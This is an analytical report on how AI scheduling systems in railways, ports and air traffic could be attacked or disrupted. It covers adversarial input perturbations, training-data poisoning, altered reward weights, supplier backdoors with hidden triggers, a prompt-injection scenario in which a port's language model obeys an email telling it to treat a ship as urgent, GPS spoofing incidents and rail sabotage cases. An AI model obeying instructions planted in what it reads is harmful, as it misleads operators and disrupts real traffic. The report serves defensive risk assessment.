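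Panda and Guo trained simulated drones to fly around one moving obstacle, then tested them with four over 100 flights. One of their attacks was meant to lengthen the flight, as a hijacker might want to do, by shifting the drone's reported position by 0.04 to 0.06 units at every time step. The training routes were about 13 units long. Drones with fixed countermeasures overcorrected and earned notably lower rewards, while a version that switched between several learned responses stayed close to its intended path. The experiment shows that a countermeasure built for one kind of error can respond badly to another, but it mainly compared defences, so it doesn't give a general figure for the harm such an attack could do.

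The research closest to railway scheduling comes from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity, railway and air traffic networks. It tested reinforcement-learning agents that manage congestion on a simulated power grid, and disturbed their inputs in three ways. Random perturbations imitated noise and faulty sensors. Gradient-based perturbations made small changes to the input in the direction that most affected the agent's decision. Learned perturbations came from a second AI program, trained against the agent to find changes that disrupt its decisions.

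Every scheduler has to cope with random errors, so random noise is a useful baseline for judging gradient-based and learned perturbations. If either does far more damage than random noise of the same size, ordinary reliability testing will overstate how well the agent would withstand an attacker.

Some of this also applies to trains and aircraft. *AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024), the project's position paper, explains that all three kinds of network fit the same mathematical model, a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A program that disturbs a grid agent's observations can therefore be adapted to disturb a train dispatcher's in the same way.

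A percentage loss measured on a power grid would be a poor guide to how late trains would run. When a power line drops out, electricity shifts to other lines at once and may overload them, whereas a railway scheduler's mistakes build up as delays.

The project has built simulators for all three sectors. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a page on CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, covers the year to September 2025. It describes programs that imitate cyberattacks and failures in each sector, along with 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, but gives no results for railways or air traffic. In CORDIS's list of the project's publications, the only paper on robustness to perturbed inputs deals with power grids.

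There appear to be no published attack tests on train-rescheduling systems, and none of the experiments above involved forecasts of ship arrival times. The claim that an attacker could seriously degrade a learned train scheduler is therefore an inference from other kinds of network. Researchers could test it in Flatland, the railway simulator, by falsifying some trains' reported positions, measuring the real delay that results, and comparing it with the delay from random errors of the same size.

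### Corrupting what the software learns

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, so the attack can work even when the live data is accurate. Suppose a model forecasts the express's arrival by averaging its last 250 runs. An attacker who altered 26 of those records to show the train arriving 10 minutes later would make the forecast just over a minute later, which is enough to reverse the order of trains at the junction. The software would then make the wrong choice on every similar morning without further interference.

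Some models are much easier to move than an average. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, studied road traffic, where many models learn from data that drivers' phones and vehicles send in. Earlier attacks mostly aimed to make a model less accurate. This one steers the model towards a particular wrong result that the attacker has chosen in advance:

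minimise |S(x) − y*|, subject to ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ δ

In this formula, x̄ is the original training data and x is the poisoned version. S(x) is the model that results from training on x, y* is the model the attacker wants, and δ now stands for the limit on the change. One optimisation problem sits inside another, because the attacker searches for the best poisoned data and must work out what the victim would learn from each candidate.

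The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts whether a vehicle will change lanes from its sideways speed and the gap in front of it. The model was trained on recorded journeys on an American highway and gave more weight to the gap (−13.34) than to the speed (−7.64). The researchers tried to make the two weights equal by altering one data point at a time, keeping every value physically plausible. Slight changes to four data points moved the model's decision boundary substantially and made the two features equally important.

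The type of model helps explain why the number was as small as four. It was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups of examples. The boundary's position depends mainly on the examples closest to it, so moving a few of those moves the boundary. A forecast based on an average over many journeys doesn't depend so heavily on a few examples.

The attacker in this study also knew all of the training data and the entire model. The mathematical guarantee that the attack succeeds applies to models with a single best solution, which neural networks often lack. The experiment supports the claim that a little poisoned data can redirect some models, but it measured only the change in the model and did not test whether traffic slowed down, or by how much.

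How easily an attacker could corrupt training data depends on where the data comes from. If a railway's model is trained only on the railway's own signalling records, an attacker would need an insider or a way into the archive. Airports and ports depend more on data from other companies, and anyone who regularly submits off-block times or ship arrival times also adds to the training data for later models.

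An attacker could corrupt a scheduler that learns in a simulator by altering the simulator's assumptions, such as how often trains break down. The software would then prepare for the wrong conditions. Mohanty and colleagues also trained Flatland agents by imitation learning, in which software copies examples of good decisions. Someone who tampered with those examples could directly teach the agents to make bad decisions.

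If training data were poisoned, staff would see forecasts that are consistently wrong in one direction, or a scheduler that favours certain options for no clear reason. Models trained on clean data can have the same faults, so the poisoning could remain hidden until someone investigated the bias. Recovery would then be slow, because the operator would have to find the bad records and retrain the model.

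### Changing the goal or the limits

An attacker who controls the scheduler's settings can corrupt its decisions without changing any data. Suppose the attacker lowers the weight of the express's minutes from 3 to 1.5, just below the break-even point. The weighted total is then 9.5 if the express goes first and 9 if the regional train does, so the software sends the regional train first. The express passengers lose as much time as they would with the false forecast, even though every forecast is correct.

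Someone could also corrupt the scheduler's constraints. The software assumes that each train occupies the junction for 4 minutes, which allows 15 trains an hour. If someone changes that to 5 minutes, the software will schedule at most 12, and the junction loses a fifth of its capacity. The timetable would just look cautious. Shortening the interval to 3 minutes would be much easier to notice, because the software would plan for 20 trains an hour, the interlocking would hold many of them at red signals, and the plan would visibly fail.

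Changing the scheduler's settings normally requires an administrator's account or an insider's help, which is more than a false delay report requires. Somebody could detect the change almost immediately by comparing the current settings with the approved ones. Otherwise, a wrong weight could last until the next review, because dispatchers see its effects as policy. Dispatchers who complain that express trains keep losing time might be told that management must have intended it.

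Schedulers trained by reinforcement learning are harder to inspect because their goals are set through rewards during training. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, cites research on falsifying and delaying those rewards. A delayed reward can lead the program to credit the wrong action. Changing the reward formula can also corrupt training. In Flatland, setting the weight β to zero would leave trains with no incentive to give way. The finished scheduler can run without the reward formula, so an auditor who examined the installed software would find no altered setting and would have to check the training records or test the scheduler's behaviour.

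### A compromised supplier or update

Most operators buy their planning software, so an attacker who gets into the supplier's development systems could make any of the changes described above before delivery. They could also corrupt a ready-made model that the supplier obtained elsewhere, or replace a genuine update with a fake one. This takes more skill and patience than misusing one airline's account, but the operator then installs the corrupted software itself.

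Shared suppliers extend the reach of such an attack. The company behind SMART, for example, has also made planning software for airlines. A flaw introduced at such a supplier could in principle affect several organisations that might otherwise notice one another's mistakes.

Staff could detect an update that made every decision worse by comparing results from before and after its installation. A careful attacker would therefore prefer a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, such as a certain combination of weather and traffic. The software would pass its acceptance tests because those tests are unlikely to include the trigger. When the trigger did occur, staff could blame the scheduler's poor performance on the difficult conditions, in which uncompromised schedulers also perform poorly. The backdoor could stay hidden for as long as the operator kept using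 the model.

### Instructions hidden in messages

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, process instructions and information as the same kind of text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing an instruction in material the model is only supposed to read. SINTRA, a research project on using AI to detect threats and crime, lists prompt injection, data poisoning and sensor manipulation among the weaknesses that can compromise operational decisions.

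A port might use a language model to read emails from shipping agents and pass the arrival details to its berth planner. One email could contain a sentence telling the software to treat the ship as urgent. The software might obey that instruction, even though a human planner would find it odd or funny. The attacker only has to send a message that the system will read, and needs no account or technical access.

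The planner would see a ship with a high priority and perhaps a fluent explanation. The email would remain in the records, so an investigator could find the cause fairly easily once someone questioned the decision. By then, a system that acts directly might already have carried the decision out.

This route exists only if the software includes a language model. SMART, as officials describe it, has no language model to receive such an instruction. The word "agent" in the name of Qingdao's Berth Planning Agent doesn't show whether that system uses one. An operator can also introduce the weakness later by adding a language model to summarise messages for a conventional planner.

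### Why bother, when ransomware exists?

A sceptic can fairly object that criminals have a much easier option in ransomware, which makes an organisation's files unusable until it pays. The attacker needs no knowledge of junctions, berths or reward formulas, and the same program works against a port, a hospital or a school. Victims also notice ransomware at once, which they must do before they will pay to end the attack. A criminal who made the order of trains slightly worse would have nothing to sell.

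Secretly making a scheduler's decisions worse may suit an attacker who wants to avoid discovery. A government might want to slow another country's ports without obvious sabotage. A dishonest employee of a shipping line might want its vessels to get berths sooner, and would benefit only as long as nobody investigated.

Staying hidden limits what such an attacker can do, though, and some invented but plausible numbers show how. Suppose the total weighted delay at a busy junction varies around a stable average with a standard deviation of σ = 20 minutes a day. An attacker adds m minutes every day. With a simple statistical test, the added delay stands out from chance once it exceeds two standard errors, which takes about

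n = (2σ / m)² days

If the attacker adds 40 minutes of weighted delay a day, the change stands out after one day. At 4 minutes a day, detection takes about 100 days, and by then the attacker has caused 400 minutes of delay, ten times as much, but in daily amounts that passengers would never distinguish from normal service. Ransomware that shut down the control room could cause more than 400 minutes of weighted delay in a morning. Staff who compared each forecast with the actual arrival would catch the slower attack long before day 100.

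The sceptic is right about attackers who want money or immediate chaos. Corrupting a scheduler makes more sense for someone who wants a small, lasting advantage, or who plans to wait for a day when one bad decision will do unusual damage. The attack on the simulated aircraft resembles the second strategy because it used a few well-timed interventions.

Discovering poisoned training data can also be more disruptive than the attack itself. The organisation may not know when the poisoning began, which backups are clean, or which other models were trained on the same records. Until it finds out, the cautious choice is to switch the scheduler off and run the service by hand. After a ransomware attack, by contrast, the organisation knows roughly when its systems stopped working and can look for an earlier backup.

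## What happens when position signals are jammed or falsified?

Ships and aircraft get their positions mainly from satellite signals, and planning software uses the positions they transmit to predict when they will arrive. Anyone with a suitable radio transmitter can jam the satellite signals, which blocks them, or spoof them, which replaces them with false ones. In some regions this happens every day. Most known interference seems to come from armed forces trying to divert drones and missiles, and it disrupts civilian traffic as a side effect. There is no public evidence that anyone has aimed it at a berth planner or an air traffic forecast, so its effect on planning software has to be inferred.

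### How a receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite continuously transmits the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get the distance. With a perfect clock it would need three satellites. Its clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so it treats the clock error as a fourth unknown and uses at least four satellites:

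ρ_i = |x − s_i| + c · b

Here ρ_i is the measured distance to satellite i, s_i is that satellite's position, x is the receiver's position in three coordinates, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. A clock error of a millionth of a second makes every measured distance wrong by about 300 metres. Solving the equations also gives the receiver an accurate time, which many communications networks use to stay synchronised.

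GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are faint at the surface. In *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, Jacobs compares them to the light of a 20-watt bulb spread across the Earth. A much closer transmitter on the same frequency can easily drown them out. The engineer Ivo Müürsepp describes jamming as "shouting over the real signal" in ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*.

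In spoofing, false signals change the distances a receiver measures to satellites, so it solves its equations correctly but gets the wrong position, the wrong time or both. The ordinary civilian GPS signal has a public format and no digital signature, so most receivers cannot verify that a signal came from a satellite. A jammed receiver usually raises an alarm, but a spoofed one may keep showing a position that looks normal.

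Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed to anyone with a receiver. Aircraft have a similar system, ADS-B, and neither system authenticates its messages. If a ship's satellite navigation receiver is spoofed, the crew will unknowingly broadcast a false position. Someone else could also transmit messages in the name of a ship that is nowhere near. In both cases the port's software receives a correctly formatted message with the wrong position.

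### Three accidents at sea

On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia, 304 metres long, ran aground near the Eliza Shoals on its way from Sudan to Jeddah. The ship-tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that interference had given the crew a false position (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*). The company's expert calls it jamming, but he describes spoofing, in which a receiver accepts fake signals as genuine. The day before the grounding, a British naval reporting centre had warned of interference in the Red Sea lasting several hours at a time.

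The false positions also confused people ashore. Riviera (2025), a shipping news outlet, used AIS data to place the stranded ship about 100 nautical miles from Jeddah, while the claims firm WK Webster (2025) placed it about 20 miles northwest of the city. One earlier AIS position was about 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025).

This is strong evidence that someone interfered with signals around the ship, but weaker evidence that the interference caused the grounding, because AIS data do not show what the officers saw on their displays or whether they checked the radar. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the shipping line has not publicly confirmed spoofing. No official investigation report appears to be public, so spoofing remains the suspected cause.

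The link is weaker still for the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn. Just after midnight on 17 June 2025, Front Eagle was carrying about two million barrels of crude oil in the Gulf of Oman when it turned sharply right, and the two ships collided and caught fire. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports GPS interference in the area at the time. gCaptain reported that the Joint Maritime Information Center, part of a US-led naval coalition, had just warned of interference from around the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas.

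The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates nevertheless blamed the collision on a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025). The ministry relied on preliminary information and did not link the collision to the interference. Front Eagle's owner also called it a navigational incident. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reports interference with the ship's AIS on 15 June, more than 24 hours before the collision. A false position on a screen could have contributed to a misjudgement, but radar shows nearby ships without relying on satellites, so any explanation that blames the interference must also account for why radar did not prevent the collision.

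In the best-documented accident, which involved no attack, the ferry Marco Polo ran aground off southern Sweden on 22 October 2023 with 75 people on board, damaging its hull and causing a major oil spill. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) traced the loss of position to an old GPS receiver whose software could not handle dates after 21 October. Sweden's satellite positioning service had registered no GPS disruption in the area.

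Several alarms sounded at 02:00, just as the officers changed watch. The electronic chart switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading, speed and the earlier effect of currents. After the crew acknowledged the alarms, only small markings on the screen showed that the position was an estimate. The estimate included a drift of two degrees to starboard, but the ship was drifting two or three degrees to port. At 17 knots, an error of four to five degrees puts a ship about 2.4 to 3 nautical miles off its line after two hours.

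The ferry therefore passed west of an island while its chart showed it passing to the east. It hit a shoal at 05:13, carried on because the chart still showed it on the planned route, and got stuck at 05:24. An hour later the master told the rescue centre that he was in water 30 metres deep, but the operator could see from the ship's AIS track that it was aground.

The crew could have found the error. A second GPS receiver was working, and a switch at the chart table would have connected it to the navigation system. The radar showed the real coastline, but the echo sounder, which measures depth, was off. The investigators concluded that the cause was the ship's poor procedures after the loss of GPS, and that the crew's reliance on one method of navigation contributed. Spoofing could be harder to notice than this fault because it can happen without setting off an alarm.

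### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Interference grew sharply when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The maritime analysis company Windward counted more than 1,100 commercial ships affected that day, and displays showed some of them at airports or a nuclear power plant. Another firm logged 1,735 events on 655 vessels by 3 March, most lasting three to four hours (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*).

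Recorded transits of the strait by cargo ships fell from 98 on 28 February to 4 on 5 March, according to JMIC (2026). Interference explains only part of that drop, because ships were also under attack and insurers had withdrawn cover. The count also includes only ships transmitting AIS, and Hunt reports that some tankers' signals could not be received, so some ships may have passed through uncounted.

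By 3 May, JMIC described the interference as sporadic and below its March level. In June, however, jamming affected 970 ships a day in the strait, an expert told a British parliamentary hearing, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills* (2026). In November, interference affected several hundred ships on some days. The National says the Gulf accounts for 98% of recorded GPS jamming worldwide. Windward's global average for the third quarter was 5,131 incidents a day, as reported in PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* (2026). The figures are consistent only if the sources count differently, for instance because one ship can have several incidents in a day, so they show the scale of the problem better than its trend.

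The National calls Iran the main instigator of the jamming. Analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* think the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might be jamming signals too, since this could protect them against satellite-guided weapons. When Jacobs wrote, neither Iran nor any foreign military had accepted responsibility.

This interference could also affect ports far from the war. If a company trains an arrival-forecasting model on archived AIS tracks without removing the false positions, the model learns from ship movements that never happened. The effect would resemble data poisoning, although nobody intended it.

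### How a false position reaches the crane and the train

Suppose a container ship is sailing to a port at 15 knots (the numbers here are invented). At 04:00 it has 165 nautical miles to go, so it will arrive at 15:00. Spoofing moves its reported AIS position 45 miles further along the route. The port's software divides the remaining 120 miles by 15 knots and predicts an arrival at 12:00. A real AI model would also use weather and past voyages, but it would still start from the false position.

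Software can easily reject a sudden jump of 45 miles, because no ship moves that fast. It could reject the jumps recorded in early 2025 even more easily, since Windward put their average at 6,300 kilometres. A false position that gradually moved 45 miles ahead over nine hours would be harder to catch, because the ship would seem to have sailed at 20 knots instead of 15.

The port has one suitable berth, which is free from noon, and has promised it to the large ship when it arrives. Unloading will take ten hours. A feeder, a small ship that serves minor ports, is waiting at anchor and needs the same berth for three hours. Sixty of the large ship's containers are due to leave on a freight train at 20:00.

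| Decision | With the true position | With the false position |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted arrival | 15:00 | 12:00 |
| Berth | Feeder from 12:00 to 15:00, then the large ship | Empty from 12:00, reserved for the large ship |
| Pilot | Meets the ship at 14:00 | Goes out for 11:00 and finds no ship |
| Cranes | Four crews start on the large ship at 15:00 | Four crews start at 12:00 and wait three hours |
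| Trucks | Arrive from 16:00 | Arrive from 13:00 and queue |
| Containers for the train | Unloaded first, ready by 17:00 | Planned for 18:00, actually ready at 21:00 |

The pilot discovers the error at 11:00. The feeder needs two hours to raise its anchor and reach the quay, so it could occupy the berth from 13:00 to 16:00. If staff allow this, the large ship waits one hour. If they keep the berth free as promised, the feeder waits until 01:00, 13 hours later than it would have started with correct data.

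Staff have four hours to change the unloading order before the large ship arrives. If nobody remembers the train, it leaves without the 60 containers, and they wait 24 hours for the next one because of a three-hour error in the forecast.

Much of the damage therefore depends on how soon someone checks the reported position against another source. If the port's radar had shown at 09:00 that the ship was not where AIS placed it, the feeder could have berthed at noon and the trucks could have come later. A direct-acting system would leave less time for that check than an advisory one.

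PortNews reports a British government estimate that a seven-day satellite outage would cost port operations £1.31 billion and shipping £183 million. Because a false position can go unnoticed, unlike an outage, the figures do not measure the cost of spoofing, but they suggest that ports have about seven times as much to lose as ships.

### What a crew can check

Several screens on a ship's bridge can depend on satellites. In October 2025, JMIC (2025) received reports of interference affecting the electronic chart, the radar's plotting aid, AIS and the distress radio station. An officer who checks the chart against AIS may be comparing two results of the same false signal, a common-cause failure.

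The radar echo itself does not depend on outside position signals, because the ship's own antenna sends out a pulse and the radar times its return from the coast or another vessel. Officers can also find the ship's position by taking visual bearings on two or more landmarks and drawing them on a chart to see where the lines cross. They have fewer options in fog or far from land. On 1 October 2026 Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised crews to practise these methods, along with dead reckoning and navigation by the stars. Even radar may not be reliable in a war zone. According to gCaptain, a European Union naval centre warned in March that disruptions around Hormuz had also affected radar and communications.

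Pilots have more backups when position signals fail. Many aircraft have inertial navigation, which measures acceleration and rotation to calculate how far the aircraft has moved from a known position. It needs no outside signal, but its error grows with time. At many airports, pilots can also land using the Instrument Landing System, which guides them with radio beams from the ground.

Air traffic controllers can locate an aircraft without relying on the position it broadcasts. Estonian controllers use secondary radar and multilateration, according to ERR's *GPS-i häireid on tulnud aina juurde, kuid lennuohutus siiani ei kannata*. Secondary radar sends a signal to the aircraft's transponder and calculates the position from the direction and timing of the reply. Multilateration calculates it from the differences in when the same transmission reaches several ground stations. An aircraft with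 a spoofed receiver still transmits from its real location, so both methods find it. An arrival manager that uses these positions will not assign the aircraft a runway slot based on the spoofed position.

On the evening of 9 November 2026, GPS interference over the Netherlands and nearby countries affected about 80 aircraft for about 20 minutes. It disrupted the satellite-based approaches of seven flights to Amsterdam, all of which landed safely with help from controllers. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) reports that the Dutch air traffic service considers deliberate jamming the likely cause. One analyst suspects a transmitter on a ship in the North Sea, but nobody has established the source.

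Interference is much more common around the Baltic. A Finnish aviation official says in ERR News' *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions* that it extends across practically all of Finland but has not caused a dangerous situation in the air. Tallinn's airport is unaffected because radio waves travel in straight lines and the curve of the Earth shields low-flying aircraft. On 3 November 2026, aircraft recorded interference from the Baltic to the Black Sea. Suspicion fell on Russia, but no government had officially named a culprit, and allied anti-drone equipment may have caused some of it, according to Libertad Digital's *¿Guerra electrónica contra Europa?* (2026). Hunt quotes an analyst who calls interference "endemic" in parts of the Middle East as well.

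The officials who describe flying as safe also run or regulate the service, so they have a reason to reassure the public, but the flights to Amsterdam support their claim. The known harm in the Baltic is disruption. In 2024 Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia after pilots twice abandoned a landing, and a year later a Ryanair flight to Vilnius had to land in Warsaw, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Królewiec zgłusza sygnał GPS na wschodnim Bałtyku. Konsekwencje dla żeglugi*. Even an aircraft that only repeats its approach needs another runway slot. If a runway handles 30 landings an hour, seven repeated approaches take up 14 minutes of its capacity, and the arrival manager has to delay other flights.

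### Why trains depend less on satellites

Railways could detect trains long before satellite navigation existed. Track circuits detect a train's wheels, and other equipment counts axles into and out of each section. Neither method depends on the train's reported position, so jamming a satellite signal cannot make the interlocking register an occupied section as empty.

Trains running under the European Train Control System (ETCS) estimate the position they report using on-board sensors, and correct it at beacons between the rails. If the sensors misjudge distance by up to 5% and the beacons are a kilometre apart, the error cannot exceed 50 metres. Each beacon transmits only to a train directly above it, so a distant transmitter cannot fake its signal as easily as it can fake a satellite's.

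Satellite positioning is also unsuitable for some of this work because tunnels and station roofs block the signal. Parallel tracks may be only a few metres apart, so a small error can show a train on the wrong line. Operators do use satellite positions to inform passengers and track freight wagons. A false position in those systems could mislead a dispatcher or a planning system about a late train, much as the false forecast did at the junction, but the interlocking would still keep the trains apart.

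Locating trains by satellite could make railways cheaper to run, especially on quiet rural lines where few trains share the cost of maintaining trackside equipment. Software on the train would compare its satellite position with a digital map and correct its distance estimate at chosen points, as if the train had passed a beacon. Jamming would make the train's position less certain, and a fail-safe design would then slow or stop the train. A jammer beside the line could therefore cause delays that it cannot cause today.

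Spoofing would become a safety problem if the railway also removed its track circuits and relied on the trains' position reports to decide which track was free. If a false signal placed a train 500 metres ahead of its real position, the control system might release track that the rear of the train still occupied and allow another train to enter it. To prevent this, the software would have to compare the satellite position with readings from the wheel and inertial sensors, and treat the track as occupied whenever they disagreed.

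## Can systems that prevent collisions be used to stop traffic?

Railway signalling can be used to stop traffic because it halts trains whenever it cannot confirm that the track ahead is clear, even if the danger is not real. The evidence comes from deliberate disruptions in the Netherlands and Poland and a technical fault in Germany. None of these incidents involved AI or required anyone to break into a computer.

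### Why a false train stops real ones

A train's axles short the track circuit, so the section reads as occupied and the signals leading into it turn red. The circuit's relay responds to any loss of current, so a stray piece of metal can have the same effect as an axle.

Engineers accept some needless stops because reporting an occupied section as empty could let a second train hit the first. They could make needless stops rarer by requiring stronger evidence of a train before the signals turn red, but a light train on rusty rails conducts poorly, and a stricter track circuit might miss it. That risk limits how far a railway can protect itself against false detections.

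### Thirty places in the Netherlands

Faults began on the Dutch network at about 5:30 a.m. on 15 September 2026, the day the king opens the parliamentary year. Staff from ProRail, the company that manages the tracks, found conducting objects that someone had put at the sites on purpose, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ Новини's *Саботаж парализира железопътния транспорт в Нидерландия* (2026). The equipment was registering empty sections of track as occupied. Deutschlandfunk's *Störungen im Bahnverkehr* (2026) describes disruption across the whole network during the morning rush. It was worst in the north, centre and east, and also affected the lines to Schiphol airport.

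Counts of the sabotage on the Dutch rail network differ. CNA's *Dutch rail network crippled by suspected sabotage* (2026) gives around 30 locations, while the member of parliament Teunissen, in *Uitblijvende communicatie rondom de grootschalige sabotage op het spoor op Prinsjesdag* (2026), asks the government to confirm 27. Hart van Nederland's *ProRail heeft weinig camerabeelden van sabotage op spoor* (2026) reports more than 35 faults. Some sources count places and others count faults, and people put more objects on the track during the day, which probably explains most of the difference.

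ProRail knew which sections had faults but not where in each section the object lay. Staff therefore had to walk the line to find it, a spokesperson explains in de Nederlandse Vereniging's *Prinsjesdag 2026* (2026). Trains began running again the same day. IamExpat's *Two arrested over Dutch rail sabotage that disrupted 44.000 journeys* cites a government answer saying that the national operator NS later estimated that 40 disruptions had prevented more than 44,000 passenger journeys.

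ProRail's chief executive said the safety system had worked as it should. However, the system apparently failed to register one object near Steenwijk, and a train hit it. The train stayed on the rails and nobody was hurt, according to *Поезд мог сойти с рельсов* (2026), from the Latvian news site bb.lv.

Police arrested a man and a woman on 12 November on suspicion of telling people at a meeting how to cause such disruption. On 1 December they arrested another man on suspicion of direct involvement in the south of the country. Blik op Nieuws' *Opnieuw verdachte (56) opgepakt in onderzoek naar spoorincidenten op Prinsjesdag* (2026) reports that all three were released on the day of their arrest but remain suspects. If the suspicion about the meeting is correct, a short explanation was enough to teach people how to do it.

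### One radio fault in Germany

At 10:30 pm on 23 June 2026, Germany lost GSM-R, the digital radio that connects train drivers with control centres. All trains stopped, including freight trains, suburban services and those of private companies, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Nach Ausfall des Zugfunks* (2026). This stoppage did not involve a false train on the track. Halting was the safe response because control centres had lost their main means of warning drivers about an emergency.

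A nationwide GSM-R outage halted German trains for about two hours. Finding the fault took 90 minutes, and the first trains moved about half an hour later, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Funkstörung bei der Bahn*. SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026) found no evidence of an attack, but it reported that engineers had solved the problem in about 90 minutes, which was only the time taken to find the fault.

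Three days after the failure, Deutsche Bahn explained what had happened. finanzen.at's *WDH* (2026), a news agency report, gives the sequence:

1. Staff replaced a network switch, a component that distributes data, as part of planned maintenance.
2. The replacement triggered a software error.
3. The error should have raised an automatic alert, which would have moved the radio to a twin system. No alert came, so the radio stayed on the faulty system.
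4. Staff first had to rule out a cyberattack, and only then switched to the twin system by hand.

The twin system and another backup, which uses the public mobile network, both worked, but neither helped at first because they depended on an alert that the faulty system failed to send. Deutsche Bahn has since paused replacement of these components until the manufacturer fixes the error. It also plans to do maintenance only between midnight and 4:00, on whichever system is not in use.

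Checking for a cyberattack made sense, since an intruder might have been waiting to damage the twin system too. But the possibility of an attack lengthened the recovery from an accident. Operators of AI planning software would face the same delay whenever they could not tell a bug from sabotage.

### False emergency signals in Poland

Polish trains carry radio-stop equipment, which lets railway staff who see a danger send a signal that brakes the trains in range. On 27 August 2023, two men sent the signal several times in the Białystok region, in the north-east, although there was no danger. They stopped 18 passenger and freight trains or put them at risk of stopping, according to the indictment reported in TVN24's *Po sygnałach radio-stop pociągi nagle stawały. Sąd łagodzi kary*.

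A court convicted both men in 2025 of deliberately creating a false belief in danger. It found no serious material damage and rejected the prosecutors' claim that the men had put property at risk on a large scale. In July 2026 an appeal court reduced the sentences to a year in prison for one man and a fine of 16,000 złoty for the other, who had helped uncover the crime.

Emergency signals are hard to secure because they have to work immediately. Any check on the sender takes time or can fail, and a driver who has just seen a lorry stuck on a crossing needs the next train to brake at once.

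How far each disruption spread depended on how much of the railway relied on the part that failed. In EenVandaag's *Brandstichting legt treinverkeer plat*, the risk management professor Mariëlle Stoelinga says the Dutch network is divided into compartments as far as possible to prevent a domino effect. That would explain why it took objects at about 30 places to disrupt trains across much of the country. In Germany, the disruption needed only one component to fail, because it was part of a radio network that every train used.

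### What AI has to add to be worse

Eleven months before the sabotage, *Tijd om te handelen* (2025), a resilience analysis of the Dutch railway, warned that managers had for decades run the network for efficiency, punctuality and low cost, and had prepared for predictable risks such as bad weather and technical faults. After the sabotage, the government acknowledged in *Weerbaar spoor & Militaire mobiliteit via spoor* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), a letter to the lower house of parliament, that deliberate disruption was no longer a fictional scenario.

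Even slowing trains down can disrupt a national service. In September 2026 Polish train drivers slowed to 20 kilometres an hour at every level crossing to protest against motorists who ignore red lights there. By noon, 203 of the 290 trains run by PKP Intercity were late by an average of 37 minutes, according to insider.gr's *Πολωνία*, a total of about 7,500 minutes. Ignoring the weighting, the imaginary attacker who added 40 weighted minutes a day at one junction would need about 188 days to cause as much delay.

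Accidents and ordinary faults also belong in the comparison. When ProRail analysed why high-impact disruptions had increased, it attributed 42% to people, vehicles and animals on the track, 38.5% to equipment, 11% to problems during or after engineering work, and 8.5% to weather, according to a paper of the Tweede Kamer. IT faults fell from 50 in 2023 to 25 in 2024, with 11 in the first half of 2025, the government told the Tweede Kamer. These counts are a poor measure of the damage a software fault can do, because an outage like the German one would add only one to the total.

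An AI planner therefore matters as a target only if attacking it offers something that these simpler methods do not. An attack on the planner offers little to somebody who wants one day of chaos, because it takes more skill than placing an object on a track and may cause milder delays than a signal stuck at red.

A central planning system could be a more attractive target because an intruder could work from another country, affect every region it serves, and try again the next day. The Dutch saboteurs, by contrast, had to visit dozens of places and risked leaving evidence at each one.

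Planning software is worth protecting even though physical sabotage is easy. ProRail has about 7,000 kilometres of track and cannot watch all of it. A planning system has a limited number of accounts and data connections, which are easier to guard.

### The harm that stopping does

Stopping trains prevents collisions but can still leave passengers in difficulty. The German failure happened late in the evening and stranded many travellers at stations. Deutsche Bahn handed out taxi and hotel vouchers, but some places had no rooms left. The company also tried to provide parked trains for people to wait in. About half of all freight trains were still stopped the next morning, and a freight association expected the backlog to last for days.

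Trains cannot all restart at once. The head of Deutsche Bahn's network company said the energy needed to set so many trains in motion had slowed the recovery.

The false trains in the Netherlands also affected several level crossings and held up road traffic. If a crossing's equipment registers a train that never arrives, the barriers may stay down and force an ambulance to take another route. Some drivers or pedestrians may lose patience and cross anyway while staff are trying to get real trains moving.

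The greatest danger may come when staff restart the service before repairing the signals. They can authorise a driver to pass a red signal slowly after checking that the line is clear, but the interlocking then no longer guarantees that the track is free. A saboteur who can only produce red signals can still push a railway into working this way.

### Aircraft and ships have no red signal

An airliner has to keep moving to stay in the air, and its fuel is limited. Controllers can hold departures on the ground, but they must keep separating the aircraft already flying until each one has landed. If 30 aircraft are on their way to an airport and a fault cuts its landing capacity from 30 an hour to 10, the last would land after three hours. Many would have to divert long before then, which would give other airports extra traffic at short notice.

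A false collision warning would have a different effect in the air, where one from TCAS could make pilots climb or descend out of a safe path.

Ships can stop, but slowly. A ship that slows evenly from 15 knots to a standstill in ten minutes travels 1.25 nautical miles before it stops. It then drifts with wind and current and steers badly, and in a narrow channel it becomes an obstacle for the ships behind it. A port can safely halt its cranes and trucks, but the ships already approaching still need room to anchor.

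### Does protection make a corrupted planner harmless?

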